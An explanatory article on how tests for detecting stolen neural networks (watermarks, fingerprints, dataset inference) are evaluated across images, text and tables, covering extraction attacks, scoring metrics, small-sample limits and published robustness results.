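# How tests for stolen neural networks are evaluated on images, text and tables

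## What a verification test does and how it is scored

Model ownership verification is the task of finding out whether someone made a neural network by copying another one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program answers well on example data. Training a good one takes data, computing power and skilled labour. Many companies recover that cost by letting customers send inputs over the internet and charging for the network's answers, while the weights stay private on the company's machines. But each answer reveals a little of what the network has learned, and a competitor who collects enough answers can use them to train its own network.

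Verification takes place after someone may have copied a model. The owner of the original, called the victim model, finds a suspect model of unknown origin, runs a test on it, and uses the resulting number to decide whether to accuse anyone. Researchers have published dozens of such tests. How far to trust one depends on which models its designers tried it on, especially which ones that were not copied from the victim, and on how they turned the outcomes into a score.

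### Copying a model through its interface

Model extraction, which many papers call stealing by distillation, means training a new model on another model's answers to queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack. The copier first collects inputs, which can come from public sources and need no correct answers attached. The copier sends them to the victim model and records the answers, up to a query budget set by prices or rate limits. Some attackers choose each batch of queries based on earlier answers to learn more from fewer queries. The copier then trains a new network to reproduce the recorded answers. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) used this method to copy image classifiers with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a public collection.

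The training step depends on how much the victim reveals. If it returns a probability for every class, the copier can adjust the new network until its probabilities lie close to the victim's. A common measure of the remaining gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one input x is

Σ v(c) × log( v(c) / s(c) ), summed over the classes c,

where v(c) is the victim's probability for class c and s(c) the copy's. If the victim returns only its chosen class, the copier treats that class as the correct answer and trains in the ordinary way.

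Very simple models can be copied without any training. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the input features, w·x + b, into a probability y, and the formula is easy to invert: log(y / (1 − y)) = w·x + b. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and a copier with as many suitable equations as unknowns can solve for them. According to Zhao and colleagues, this takes one to four queries per weight. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and Juels (2016) extracted such models almost perfectly from the paid services of BigML and Amazon, and found that hiding the probabilities did not remove the risk. Solving equations seldom works on deep networks, so copiers train a model instead.

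An extracted model imitates the victim's behaviour but shares none of its weights. It may also have a different architecture (the layout of layers and connections); Maini and colleagues used smaller networks for their copies. A thief makes a derived model by altering the victim's own weights, which were either leaked or taken from a public release in breach of its licence. The alteration may be fine-tuning, which continues the training on new data; pruning, which deletes weights that matter little; or quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey and test of watermarks for image classifiers, separates the two routes by what the thief needs: altering a model requires its weights, while most forms of extraction require only access to its interface. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues,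 2024) treats recognising a slightly altered copy and recognising an extracted one as fundamentally different problems, though most evaluations include both.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two language models belong to the same family, and six of its seven families include a variant labelled "distillation". The label can mislead, because each of these variants started from the family's own weights and was then trained further on text from another, usually stronger, model. One Mistral variant, for example, was trained on text from a DeepSeek model. It is both a derived model of Mistral and an extracted model of the DeepSeek model, but the benchmark tests only whether it is linked to Mistral. Success on the benchmark is therefore evidence about detecting derived models, not extracted ones.

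### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a signal that the owner builds into a model, or into its answers, to recognise copies later. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) describes a simple kind. The owner takes some abstract images that belong to no class, assigns each one a label such as "cat" or "truck", and adds them to the training data. The model memorises these pairs. To test a suspect model, the owner shows it the same images and counts how often its answers match the assigned labels. A model unrelated to the owner's would match them only by chance.

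A fingerprint is a trait the model already has, so the owner can measure it without changing the model. In the simplest example, from Godinot and colleagues, the owner collects images that the victim misclassifies and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. A model that classifies one of these images correctly can't match the victim's error, so agreement on them is more informative than agreement on easy images. An exact copy always makes the same mistakes. Other fingerprints use inputs close to the victim's decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input changes the predicted class.

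The owner has to plant a watermark before the model goes into service, and doing so can make the model less accurate, whereas a fingerprint works on a model that has been in use for years. But if the owner draws the watermark's secret labels at random, anyone can calculate how often an innocent model would match them by luck. Godinot and colleagues point out that fingerprints come with no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, so experiments are the only way to learn how often they wrongly flag innocent models. Innocent models do share mistakes with the victim, since a photograph may be ambiguous or its official label may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who also build their fingerprint from the victim's wrong answers, first remove questions on which an unrelated model tends to pick the same wrong option.

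Abstract-image watermarks are particularly vulnerable to extraction. The copier's queries resemble ordinary data, so they rarely include the strange inputs that carry the mark, and the copy may never learn the watermark. Maini and colleagues give this as the reason why watermarks do not always survive theft. One response is to use what Lukas and colleagues call active schemes, in which the service modifies its predictions as it sends them out, so that the copier trains on marked answers.

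### What the tester can see

The owner normally has full access to the victim model and its training data, but access to the suspect model varies across three main levels. With label access, the tester sees only the class the suspect predicts. Probability access adds the probability of each class. Embedding access exposes the suspect's internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the input inside the network. Some services sell these vectors. Godinot and colleagues find finer levels in the literature, such as access to a ranked list of the top few labels. The most detailed access includes gradients, which measure how the output would change with a tiny change in the input.

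Language models fit these levels of access a little awkwardly, because they return free text. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for them into black-box ones, which use only the text, and white-box ones, which need the weights, the internal representations or the gradients. Text-only access is closest to label access, and a tester can turn it into label access by asking multiple-choice questions and noting which option the model picks, as Zhang and colleagues do.

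The level of access a test needs determines when an owner can use it. A thief who runs a public service can choose to return only labels. Deeper access generally requires the thief to cooperate or be compelled, and Maini and colleagues envision their white-box variant being used before a neutral arbitrator such as a court. Comparing a test that uses only labels with one that uses probabilities is therefore uneven, even on identical models.

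### The parts of an evaluation

Researchers cannot look up the true origin of a suspect model found in the wild, so they create suspects whose history they know. They train or download a victim model, then make stolen models from it by extraction, by altering its weights, or by both. They also collect independent models, which were made without the victim's weights or answers and which a sound test must clear. The test gives every model a score, and any model that scores at or above a threshold is classified as stolen.

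The independent models are easy to neglect, but without them an evaluation can't show whether a test distinguishes stolen models from unrelated ones. Lukas and colleagues note that a detector could always report that it had found the mark. Such a detector would survive every attack while wrongly flagging every independent model.

The choice of stolen and independent models largely determines how hard the evaluation is. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 stolen models for each task, twenty from each of six procedures. Only one of these procedures, distillation, is extraction, and the other five alter the victim's weights. Results can be summarized by AUROC, a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A test that separated the five altered kinds perfectly from the independent models, but did no better than chance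 on the extracted ones, would have an AUROC of about 0.92, the average over the six kinds. That looks like a strong result, even though the test cannot detect extraction at all. Only a breakdown by kind of theft would reveal the failure, and the paper provides one.

Sets of independent models vary just as much. An evaluator can train these models on the victim's own dataset with a different random starting point, or on different data, which makes them less like the victim and easier to recognize as independent. Training language models from scratch is too expensive, so evaluators usually use descendants of other public models, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) does. Zhang and colleagues deliberately make the task harder by including three separate families from Qwen, Alibaba's line of language models, with similar architectures and training recipes. A false positive rate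 measured on models that are easy to tell apart from the victim may not hold for a rival's product that closely resembles it.

To set a threshold, an owner needs to see how a pool of unrelated models scores, and those models should not be reused in the final test. Yang and colleagues used six stolen and six independent models to design the fingerprint and tested it on others. Several popular metrics do not require a fixed threshold, which makes methods easier to compare, but an owner still has to choose one before knowing which models are stolen.

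The data are mostly familiar benchmarks. For images they include MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (over 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes). Text evaluations now often use collections of public language models, such as LeaFBench, and take their queries from question sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Tables get the least attention. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, uses California Housing, a table of house prices and district characteristics, and CASP, a table of protein measurements. Other evaluators use census and health records.

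### The metrics

Most tests begin with a match rate. The owner picks N inputs x₁, …, x_N and writes down the expected answer yᵢ for each, which is the victim's own answer or the watermark label. For a suspect S,

match rate = (number of inputs with S(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N.

The choice of inputs matters most. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right on 95% of ordinary images must agree on at least 90% of them, so a high match rate on ordinary images is little evidence of copying. Tests also count matches differently. Zhang and colleagues ask each of 40 questions four times with the answer options rotated, for a total of 160 comparisons, and count an unreadable reply as a mismatch. Exact matching is unsuitable when the output is a quantity or a generated record instead of a class. For such tasks, *LiteGuard* attaches a small trained verifier to each fingerprint input. Each verifier scores the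 suspect model's output between 0 and 1, and the final score is the average.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the suspect were independent. With a random watermark the calculation is exact. Say the owner assigned random labels from ten classes to 20 abstract images. An innocent model matches each with probability 1/10, so the probability of k or more matches is

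p = Σ C(20, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 20,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of 20. On average an innocent model scores two matches. Ten or more would happen about seven times in a million.

Maini and colleagues obtain p-values without a watermark. Models tend to keep their training examples at a distance from the decision boundary, and the authors expect a stolen model to do the same with the victim's private training data. They estimate those distances in the suspect for m private points and m public ones, convert each into a score that should come out lower for private points, and compare the two averages with a one-sided t-test:

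t = (mean public score − mean private score) / √( (s₁² + s₂²) / m ),

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two groups of scores. A large t means a small p. If p falls below a level α fixed in advance, say 0.01, the owner declares the suspect stolen; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

In principle, α is the false positive rate of such a test, but only if innocent models behave as the null hypothesis assumes and do not tend to treat the private points differently. The p-value is calculated under that assumption, so it cannot be used to check it. The sample also consists of data points, all tested on a single suspect model. Adding points gives stronger evidence about that suspect but does not show how often the test would wrongly flag other innocent models. To measure that, an evaluation has to run the test on many innocent models and count how many it flags.

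Counting models gives two rates for any threshold θ:

TPR(θ) = stolen models scoring at least θ / all stolen models,

FPR(θ) = independent models scoring at least θ / all independent models.

The first, the true positive rate, measures detection, and the second is the false positive rate. Lowering θ raises both, or at least never reduces either. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible θ produces the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area beneath it is the AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. Yang and colleagues explain it in words as the chance that a random stolen model outscores a random independent one. As a formula,

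AUROC = (pairs in which the stolen model scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (stolen models × independent models).

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would accuse half the innocent models in the set. No owner would use those. Partial AUROC keeps only the left edge of the curve, commonly up to an FPR of α = 0.05 (here α marks the end of the range and has nothing to do with significance). With A for the area under that strip, Zhang and colleagues rescale it as

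pAUC = ½ × ( 1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2) ),

so that random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. TPR@5% is simpler still. It is the highest TPR at any threshold whose FPR does not exceed 5%. Godinot and colleagues prefer it because a false accusation costs the owner so much, and some of the newer work on language models tightens the limit to 1%.

Two further metrics concern cost. The number of queries is the count of inputs the tester has to send to the suspect, and Godinot and colleagues found that published fingerprints range from about 100 to as many as 128,000. A large number can alert the suspect's operator or burden the service. In the method of Maini and colleagues there is an added reason for thrift, since every query gives away part of the owner's private data. The accuracy lost by the protected model is

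accuracy without the watermark − accuracy with it,

both on the same test data. Cao and colleagues cite a loss of 0.5% on ImageNet from embedding only 20 watermark images, and compare it with a gain of 1% that took researchers a great deal of trial and error to achieve through better architecture. For a fingerprint this loss is zero, because the owner never touches the model.

### One set of scores, two impressions

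These metrics can differ widely on the same set of models. For example, an evaluator might have 10 stolen and 20 independent models, where two of the independent models score higher than five of the stolen ones and every other pair is ranked correctly. Of the 10 × 20 = 200 pairs of one stolen and one independent model, 2 × 5 = 10 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 190/200 = 0.95.

| Position of the threshold | Independent models flagged | FPR | Stolen models caught | TPR |
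|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above both high-scoring independent models | 0 of 20 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Between the two | 1 of 20 | 5% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Just below the lowest stolen model | 2 of 20 | 10% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

A limit of 5% permits one false alarm, but allowing it catches no more stolen models, because the five weaker ones score below both high-scoring independent models. TPR@5% is therefore 0.50. An owner who read only the AUROC would expect an excellent test and would then miss half the thefts. The partial AUROC falls between the AUROC and TPR@5%. A is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the formula gives 0.74. Some papers instead normalise by dividing A by α, which gives 0.50 for the same scores, so partial AUROCs from two papers are comparable only if both used the same convention.

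Published results also show that AUROC and the detection rate at a low false positive rate can rank methods differently. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a rival method had a higher AUROC than theirs (0.988 against 0.965) but a lower detection rate at 1% false positives (0.816 against 0.898). *SELF* (2025) reports one method with an AUROC of 0.987 and a detection rate of 0.888 at the same limit, and another with an AUROC of 0.986 and a detection rate of 0.979.

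### What small samples allow

A rate measured on only a few models is imprecise. If a test catches 5 of 10 stolen models, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. This imprecision matters more for false positives, because papers often report zero.

Suppose a test raises no false alarm among n independent models. If its true false positive rate were q, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that chance has dropped to 5%, and solving for it gives

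q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a test clears all 20 innocent models in an experiment, the limit is about 14%, so the test could still accuse one innocent model in seven. Supporting a claim of "under 5%" requires 59 independent innocent models with no false alarms, and "under 1%" requires 299. With only one innocent model, the limit is 95%. In the worked example, the threshold between the two high scorers flagged 1 model in 20, so the measured rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 22%. That limit does not account for the evaluator having chosen the threshold by looking at those same 20 scores.

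Real test sets are often of this size. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 14 unrelated pairs of models for its detailed analysis and 90 in an expanded set. The upper limit could be at best 19% with 14 pairs and about 3% with 90. The paper also reports TPR at 1% FPR on the expanded set. Since 1% of 90 is less than one, this figure allows no false alarms and depends on the single highest-scoring unrelated pair. With the 120 independent models used by Yang and colleagues, the limit could be as low as 2.5%.

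Even these limits assume that the n cases are independent, which pairs of models usually are not. The 411 pairs in the *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) benchmark come from 22 suspects in six families, and eight of the suspects are Qwen models. If one Qwen model resembles the victim for some incidental reason, its relatives probably will too, and their errors will be correlated. The paper therefore computes its uncertainty by suspect and by family. Zhang and colleagues have 672 unrelated pairs, drawn from 56 models in seven families. For a claim about an eighth family, the effective sample size is much closer to seven than to 672. The formula also covers only innocent models of the kind in the test set, so no number of retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers can establish a false positive rate for commercial competitors.

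### Base rates

An owner who has just obtained a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the suspect is stolen. None of the metrics above answers that, the p-value included, because the answer also depends on how common theft is among the models the owner tests. If a share π of suspects is stolen,

share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ).

The share of flagged models that are actually stolen depends on how common stolen models are among the suspects. Suppose a test has 80% detection and 5% false positives, and 1 suspect in 100 is stolen. Among 10,000 suspects, it flags 80 of the 100 stolen models and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only 80 of the 575 models it flags, or about 14%, are stolen. On a benchmark where half the models are stolen, as in the sets of Yang and colleagues, 94% of the models flagged by the same test would be stolen.

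No one knows the true share of tested models that are stolen, π, and it will differ between an owner who screens every model on a public repository and one who tests a single rival after noticing suspicious traffic. Other evidence of theft raises π before the test begins, which is a practical reason not to rely on the test alone. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and *Beyond QA Matching* warns of "unsupported accusations". For an owner who screens widely, if 1 model in 100 is stolen and the test detects 80% of stolen models, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the accusations to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low would take tests on about 370 independent models without a false alarm.

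## Image watermarks tested against a common set of attacks

Designers usually test their own watermarks against attacks they choose themselves. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, checked which attacks earlier researchers had tried on eleven published schemes for image classifiers. Ten of the schemes had been tested against at most three of six known kinds of attack, and only one of the eleven had been tested against extraction. Schemes tested against different attacks cannot be ranked, so Lee and colleagues ran all six kinds of attack on every scheme. Two months later, Lukas and colleagues posted a study with more attacks, a harder dataset (ImageNet) and a rule for deciding when a watermark is still present. The two papers were the first broad tests of watermarks under shared conditions.

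### How a copy loses a backdoor watermark

Most of the schemes are backdoor watermarks, which work like the abstract-image watermark. The owner teaches the model unlikely labels for a set of key images and later counts how many of those labels a suspect model returns. The key images may also be photographs with a white square or a fixed noise pattern added, or unrelated pictures, such as cars for a model that classifies animals. Large networks have spare capacity, so they can memorise the key images with little loss of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues measured a loss of about one percentage point for nearly every scheme.

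That spare capacity is also why a copy can lose the mark. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a tiny network. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a secret exception: the answer is also 1 whenever x₂ = −1. Writing R(z) for the larger of z and 0, and letting the network answer 1 when its score is positive, one network that does both jobs is

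victim's score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1.

On ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. At x₂ = −1 it equals x₁, which is positive, so the exception works too. A copier who sends only ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers ends up with

copy's score = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1.

The copy does the task nearly as well as the original, but at x₂ = −1 its score is never above −0.04, so it outputs 0 and the watermark is lost. No ordinary query gave the copier any information about the exception. Jia and colleagues saw a similar division in a small network for handwritten digits, where images with a white square activated different and fewer neurons than plain digits.

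### Tying the mark to the main task

Their remedy, the entangled watermark, makes the network use the same features for both jobs. The owner adds a small pattern to images of one class and labels them as another, the target class. During training, an extra term rewards the network for representing the marked images in the same way as genuine images of the target class. The term uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how far two groups of internal vectors overlap. For vectors x₁, …, x_N, each belonging to one of the groups,

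SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ),

where j runs over the other members of i's own group, k runs over all the other vectors, and T controls how much close neighbours count. If the groups lie far apart, each vector's near neighbours all belong to its own group, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Overlap makes the loss rise. On the batches that contain marked images, the network minimises

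classification loss − κ × (SNNL summed over the layers),

and the minus sign pulls the two groups together. A larger κ ties them more tightly but tends to cost accuracy. If the tie holds, a copier who learns to recognise the target class also picks up the features that respond to the mark, and stripping the mark out damages the copy's ordinary performance.

Jia and colleagues tested entangled watermarks on copies trained on the victim's answers to its own training images. They scored each mark by the share of key images that received the target label, minus the same share for an unmarked model. Over six combinations of dataset and network, copies scored 38% on average, against 6% with an ordinary backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, 19% against 8%, and results varied by 12 points or more between runs. The victim itself scored only 26% on CIFAR-10, so the original evidence for entanglement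 comes mainly from simpler data such as handwritten digits.

### The design of the shared test

Lukas and colleagues tested four plain backdoors, whose key images are abstract, noisy, unrelated or stamped with a white square. Three other schemes use a trained model to build their key. One is the entangled watermark, and the other two, Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks, use images altered to mislead a classifier. DAWN, an active scheme, returns a wrong label for a small share of queries and records which ones. The last three, Uchida, DeepMarks and DeepSigns, write a message into the weights or internal activations, so checking for it requires access to the suspect model's internals.

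The attacks fall into three classes: those that alter images before the stolen model processes them, those that alter the model's weights, and forms of extraction. An attack succeeded only if the watermark fell below a threshold and the resulting model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. The victim models scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on ImageNet, so the resulting model had to score at least about 89% and 70%, respectively.

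The original papers gave no usable rule for the threshold, so Lukas and colleagues estimated one for each scheme. They generated 100 random keys of 100 items each and measured how often unmarked models matched them by accident, using 30 models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then fitted a normal curve and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would pass 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the abstract-image mark needed 15% of its labels to match, while the noise mark needed 49%. The noise mark's threshold is probably higher because all the noise images share one label, so an unmarked model that tends to put noisy images in that class matches many of them at once. Abstract images get random labels, which keeps accidental matches near one in ten.

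On ImageNet the fitted curve is less reliable. The threshold for abstract images was 0.66%, less than one of the 100 images, so a single match counted as proof. If the labels were drawn at random from 1,000 classes, an innocent model would match at least one about 10% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), twice the intended rate. This error favours the owner, and the thief had to erase every match to succeed.

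Lee and colleagues did not use unmarked models to set a threshold, and their results vary with the threshold chosen. Plain extraction defeated 16 of their 55 marked models if an owner needs at least 10% of the key labels to match, and 26 if the owner needs at least 80%.

Lukas and colleagues ran each attack and each watermark with several settings. They let the owner choose the watermark setting that made the best attack least effective, then let the attacker respond with full knowledge of the results. A scheme's failure is therefore hard to blame on poorly chosen settings.

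### What survived

None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack on either dataset. Altering the images rarely removed a watermark. Changing the model's weights was much more effective, and at least one such attack succeeded against every scheme on CIFAR-10 and every scheme except the entangled watermark on ImageNet. Some schemes required an attack designed specifically for them. Uchida, for example, resisted all the general-purpose changes to the weights.

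Extraction was the most effective class of attack overall. The table shows two versions of it. In the first, the copier trains a new network from scratch on the victim's probabilities. In the second, the copier starts from a network already trained on other pictures.

| Watermark | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, ImageNet | Pretrained start, CIFAR-10 | Pretrained start, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
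| White square; unrelated images; abstract images | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Noise | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| Frontier Stitching | lost | kept | lost | lost |
| Blackmarks | lost | lost | lost | kept |
| Entangled | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| DAWN | kept | lost | kept | lost |
| Uchida; DeepMarks; DeepSigns | lost | lost | lost | lost |

These results come from the paper's summary table, which differs from its text in two places. In the text, Blackmarks survives training from scratch, and starting from a pretrained model removes every mark on CIFAR-10, including DAWN. Either way, no single attack removed all eleven marks on ImageNet, but a combination of two attacks removed them all on both datasets.

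The entangled watermark worked as its designers had promised against a copier who trains a network from scratch. Lukas and colleagues suggest that it failed against a copier who starts with a pretrained network because the mark sits in low-level features, the simple visual patterns that a network's early layers detect. A pretrained network already has these features, so it doesn't need to learn them from the victim. If so, tying the mark to the task protects the owner only when the copier has to learn those features from the victim's answers.

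The result for the three schemes that mark a model's internals was almost certain in advance, because an extracted model shares no weights with the victim. If its architecture differs, the procedure for reading the mark is undefined.

The extraction results also assume that the thief has plenty of suitable data. Lukas and colleagues gave the thief the whole training set without its labels, because extraction with less data often produced poor copies. When the thief had only images from a different domain, almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to count. The choice of query images may also explain why Lee and colleagues got a conflicting result, in which the unrelated-image mark kept 95% of its labels after extraction on CIFAR-10. Their thief used CIFAR-100 images and part of the CIFAR-10 test set. An owner might therefore still find the mark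 in a copy made without good data.

The designers of the entangled watermark, Frontier Stitching and DAWN had claimed that their watermarks survive any attack, which one successful attack is enough to refute. Most of the others had not said whether their idea of robustness included extraction, so their failures under extraction show a gap in protection more than they contradict a claim. The verdicts do not measure how often an owner would catch a typical thief, and the 5% false positive rate comes from a fitted curve rather than a count of false alarms on fresh innocent models. The verdicts also do not extend to text or tables. The results often changed even between the two image datasets, and Lukas and colleagues warn against inferring robustness on one from robustness on the other.

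### Later tests

In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused much of this procedure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test the four plain backdoors and a new scheme of their own. Extraction from a pretrained start again removed every mark, including theirs. However, the abstract-image mark now survived extraction from scratch, even though the rules had become harder for the owner: a thief could give up a tenth of the model's accuracy, and the threshold allowed innocent models to be flagged only 1% of the time. A likely reason is that Choi and colleagues trained the mark in from the start, while Lukas and colleagues added it to a finished model. Choi and colleagues also found that the threshold method fails when the permitted error is very small, because a few dozen unmarked models are too few to estimate how often rare false matches occur.

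More recent work treats surviving extraction as achievable and tests what a thief might do next. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, found that copies of CIFAR-10 models kept about 99% of the entangled watermark, far more than Jia and colleagues had reported. But a new removal method, applied to the marked model, cut the mark's success rate by about 91 points while lowering accuracy by only half a point. Their own scheme teaches the model an extra class of varied pictures from outside its domain. After extraction followed by the removal method, copies still gave one of two telltale labels to between 65% and 89% of the key inputs, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. The tests included DBPedia, a text dataset, where the rates for copies were 81% and 89%.

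Most figures for the newer schemes come from the schemes' own designers, a practice the 2021 tests set out to correct. *ComMark* (2025) reports a success rate of 72.7% after extraction on IMDB, a set of film reviews, its weakest result across several kinds of data. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate the theft while training the victim. They train a copy on the victim's answers, measure how badly it reproduces the key labels, and adjust the victim's weights to reduce the error. On CIFAR-10, one pass of this tuning sharply raised the mark's success rate in copies made by a separate extraction attack.

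Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, build on the toy example's principle that a copy inherits only what it imitates. They place one mark in the victim's class scores and another in its embeddings. In ten repetitions on CIFAR-100, they detected each mark in every copy trained on the output that carried it, while copies trained on the other output scored at chance. Marking lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.3 points. The method works only if the service reveals full scores, full probabilities or embeddings, so it does not cover a service that returns only labels. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a thief can evade the embedding test with changes that leave the copy useful.

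## Dataset inference and the problem of innocent models

A copied model can lack the original's watermark because the copier's queries never trigger it. Maini and colleagues therefore looked for a trace that every copy should carry. They argue that a stolen model contains information from the owner's training data, no matter how it was stolen, and that the owner holds that data. They call their fingerprinting test dataset inference.

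### From training points to a p-value

Models tend to keep their training examples far from the decision boundary, and the test relies on this pattern. A copy trained on the victim's answers should pick up some of it, because those answers depend on where the victim's boundary lies. The pattern is too weak to be useful for a single image, so the test combines evidence from many images.

The owner begins with the victim model, a set of private images from its training data, and a set of public images not used to train it. With label access, the owner measures distances using Blind Walk, which adds random noise to an image and continues in the same direction until the predicted class changes, for at most 50 steps. The owner runs 30 walks per image, using three kinds of noise, to get 30 distances. An owner who can see gradients may instead search for the smallest change that leads to each wrong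 class.

The owner then trains a scorer, a small two-layer network that turns the 30 distances into one number, on distances measured on the victim, so that private images get low scores and public images get high ones. Finally, the owner measures the same distances on the suspect, scores them, and applies the one-sided t-test to the average public and private scores. The effect size is the public average minus the private average, so a model with no trace of the private data should have an effect size near zero. Testing 100 images takes fewer than 30,000 queries.

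Maini and colleagues support the idea with a simple linear model. Each input has a label y of −1 or +1, a signal part y·u, and D further numbers that are pure noise with variance σ². After one pass over m training examples with noise parts n₁, …, n_m, the margin of a point with noise n is

margin = m‖u‖² + y n · (y₁n₁ + … + y_m n_m).

For an unseen point, the last term averages zero. For a training point, the sum includes the point's own noise, which adds n · n, or Dσ² on average. With 50,000 examples and 900 noise dimensions, the average margins of training and unseen points differ by 900σ², while the margins of individual points vary by about 6,700σ². A guess about whether a single point was in the training set is therefore right only about 53% of the time. If the owner averages over all 50,000 private points and as many public ones, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to around 10⁻²⁶.

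### The original evaluation

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Maini and colleagues simulated thieves who had the private training data, thieves who had the victim's weights, and thieves who could only query the victim's model. The table gives the p-values, mostly rounded to powers of ten, after the owner revealed ten private images.

| Suspect | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-10, gradients | CIFAR-100, labels | CIFAR-100, gradients |
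|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Distilled on the private data | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| New architecture trained on the private data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Distilled with synthetic images | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Fine-tuned victim | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Extracted from labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| Extracted from probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
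| Independent control | 0.675 | 1 | 1 | 0.545 |

Extraction left a much weaker trace than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, when the tester could see only the suspect model's labels, ten images were too few to accuse either extracted model. For the copy made from probabilities, the test needed about 40 images to reach p = 0.01, or 20 with access to gradients. The paper's main claim is therefore that the test can identify a stolen model with more than 99% confidence by revealing 50 images.

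On SVHN, testing with ten images gave p-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for every kind of theft, including a copy made by querying the victim with random noise. For ImageNet, Maini and colleagues used three publicly available networks trained on the dataset instead of attempting extraction. They treated one as the victim and tested the other two as if their makers had stolen the dataset. The test linked both to the victim, with p-values of about 10⁻³ or less.

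Every other method here would class those two networks, AlexNet and Inception V3, as independent models. Dataset inference detects shared training data regardless of how it was obtained, and classes the sharing as theft because the method assumes that the data were private.

Each CIFAR dataset had only one innocent model as a control, and clearing one model is almost no evidence about the false positive rate. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice of control also made the test easier to pass. The control was trained on the same images that the owner used as the public set when training the scorer. Training on these images tends to move them far from the model's boundary, which lowers its effect size and makes an accusation less likely. This is consistent with the original results with label access, where the controls had effect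 sizes of −0.397 on CIFAR-10 and −1.793 on CIFAR-100. A model trained on neither the owner's data nor the public set should have an effect size near zero.

### An innocent model from the other half

In December 2021, *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* reported a harder check. The experimenters trained VGG and ResNet networks on different CIFAR-10 images, then used dataset inference to test whether one was stolen from the other. It wrongly found theft in all three comparisons, with p-values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. A follow-up, *MOVE* (2022), repeats the result and attributes the failure to the assumption that an innocent model will not learn the features in the victim's training set. Both papers were promoting a rival method, so a retest by another group was useful.

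Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, randomly split the CIFAR-10 training set in half. They trained the victim on one half and an unrelated model on the other. The p-value was 10⁻²³ for the victim and 10⁻¹² for the unrelated model.

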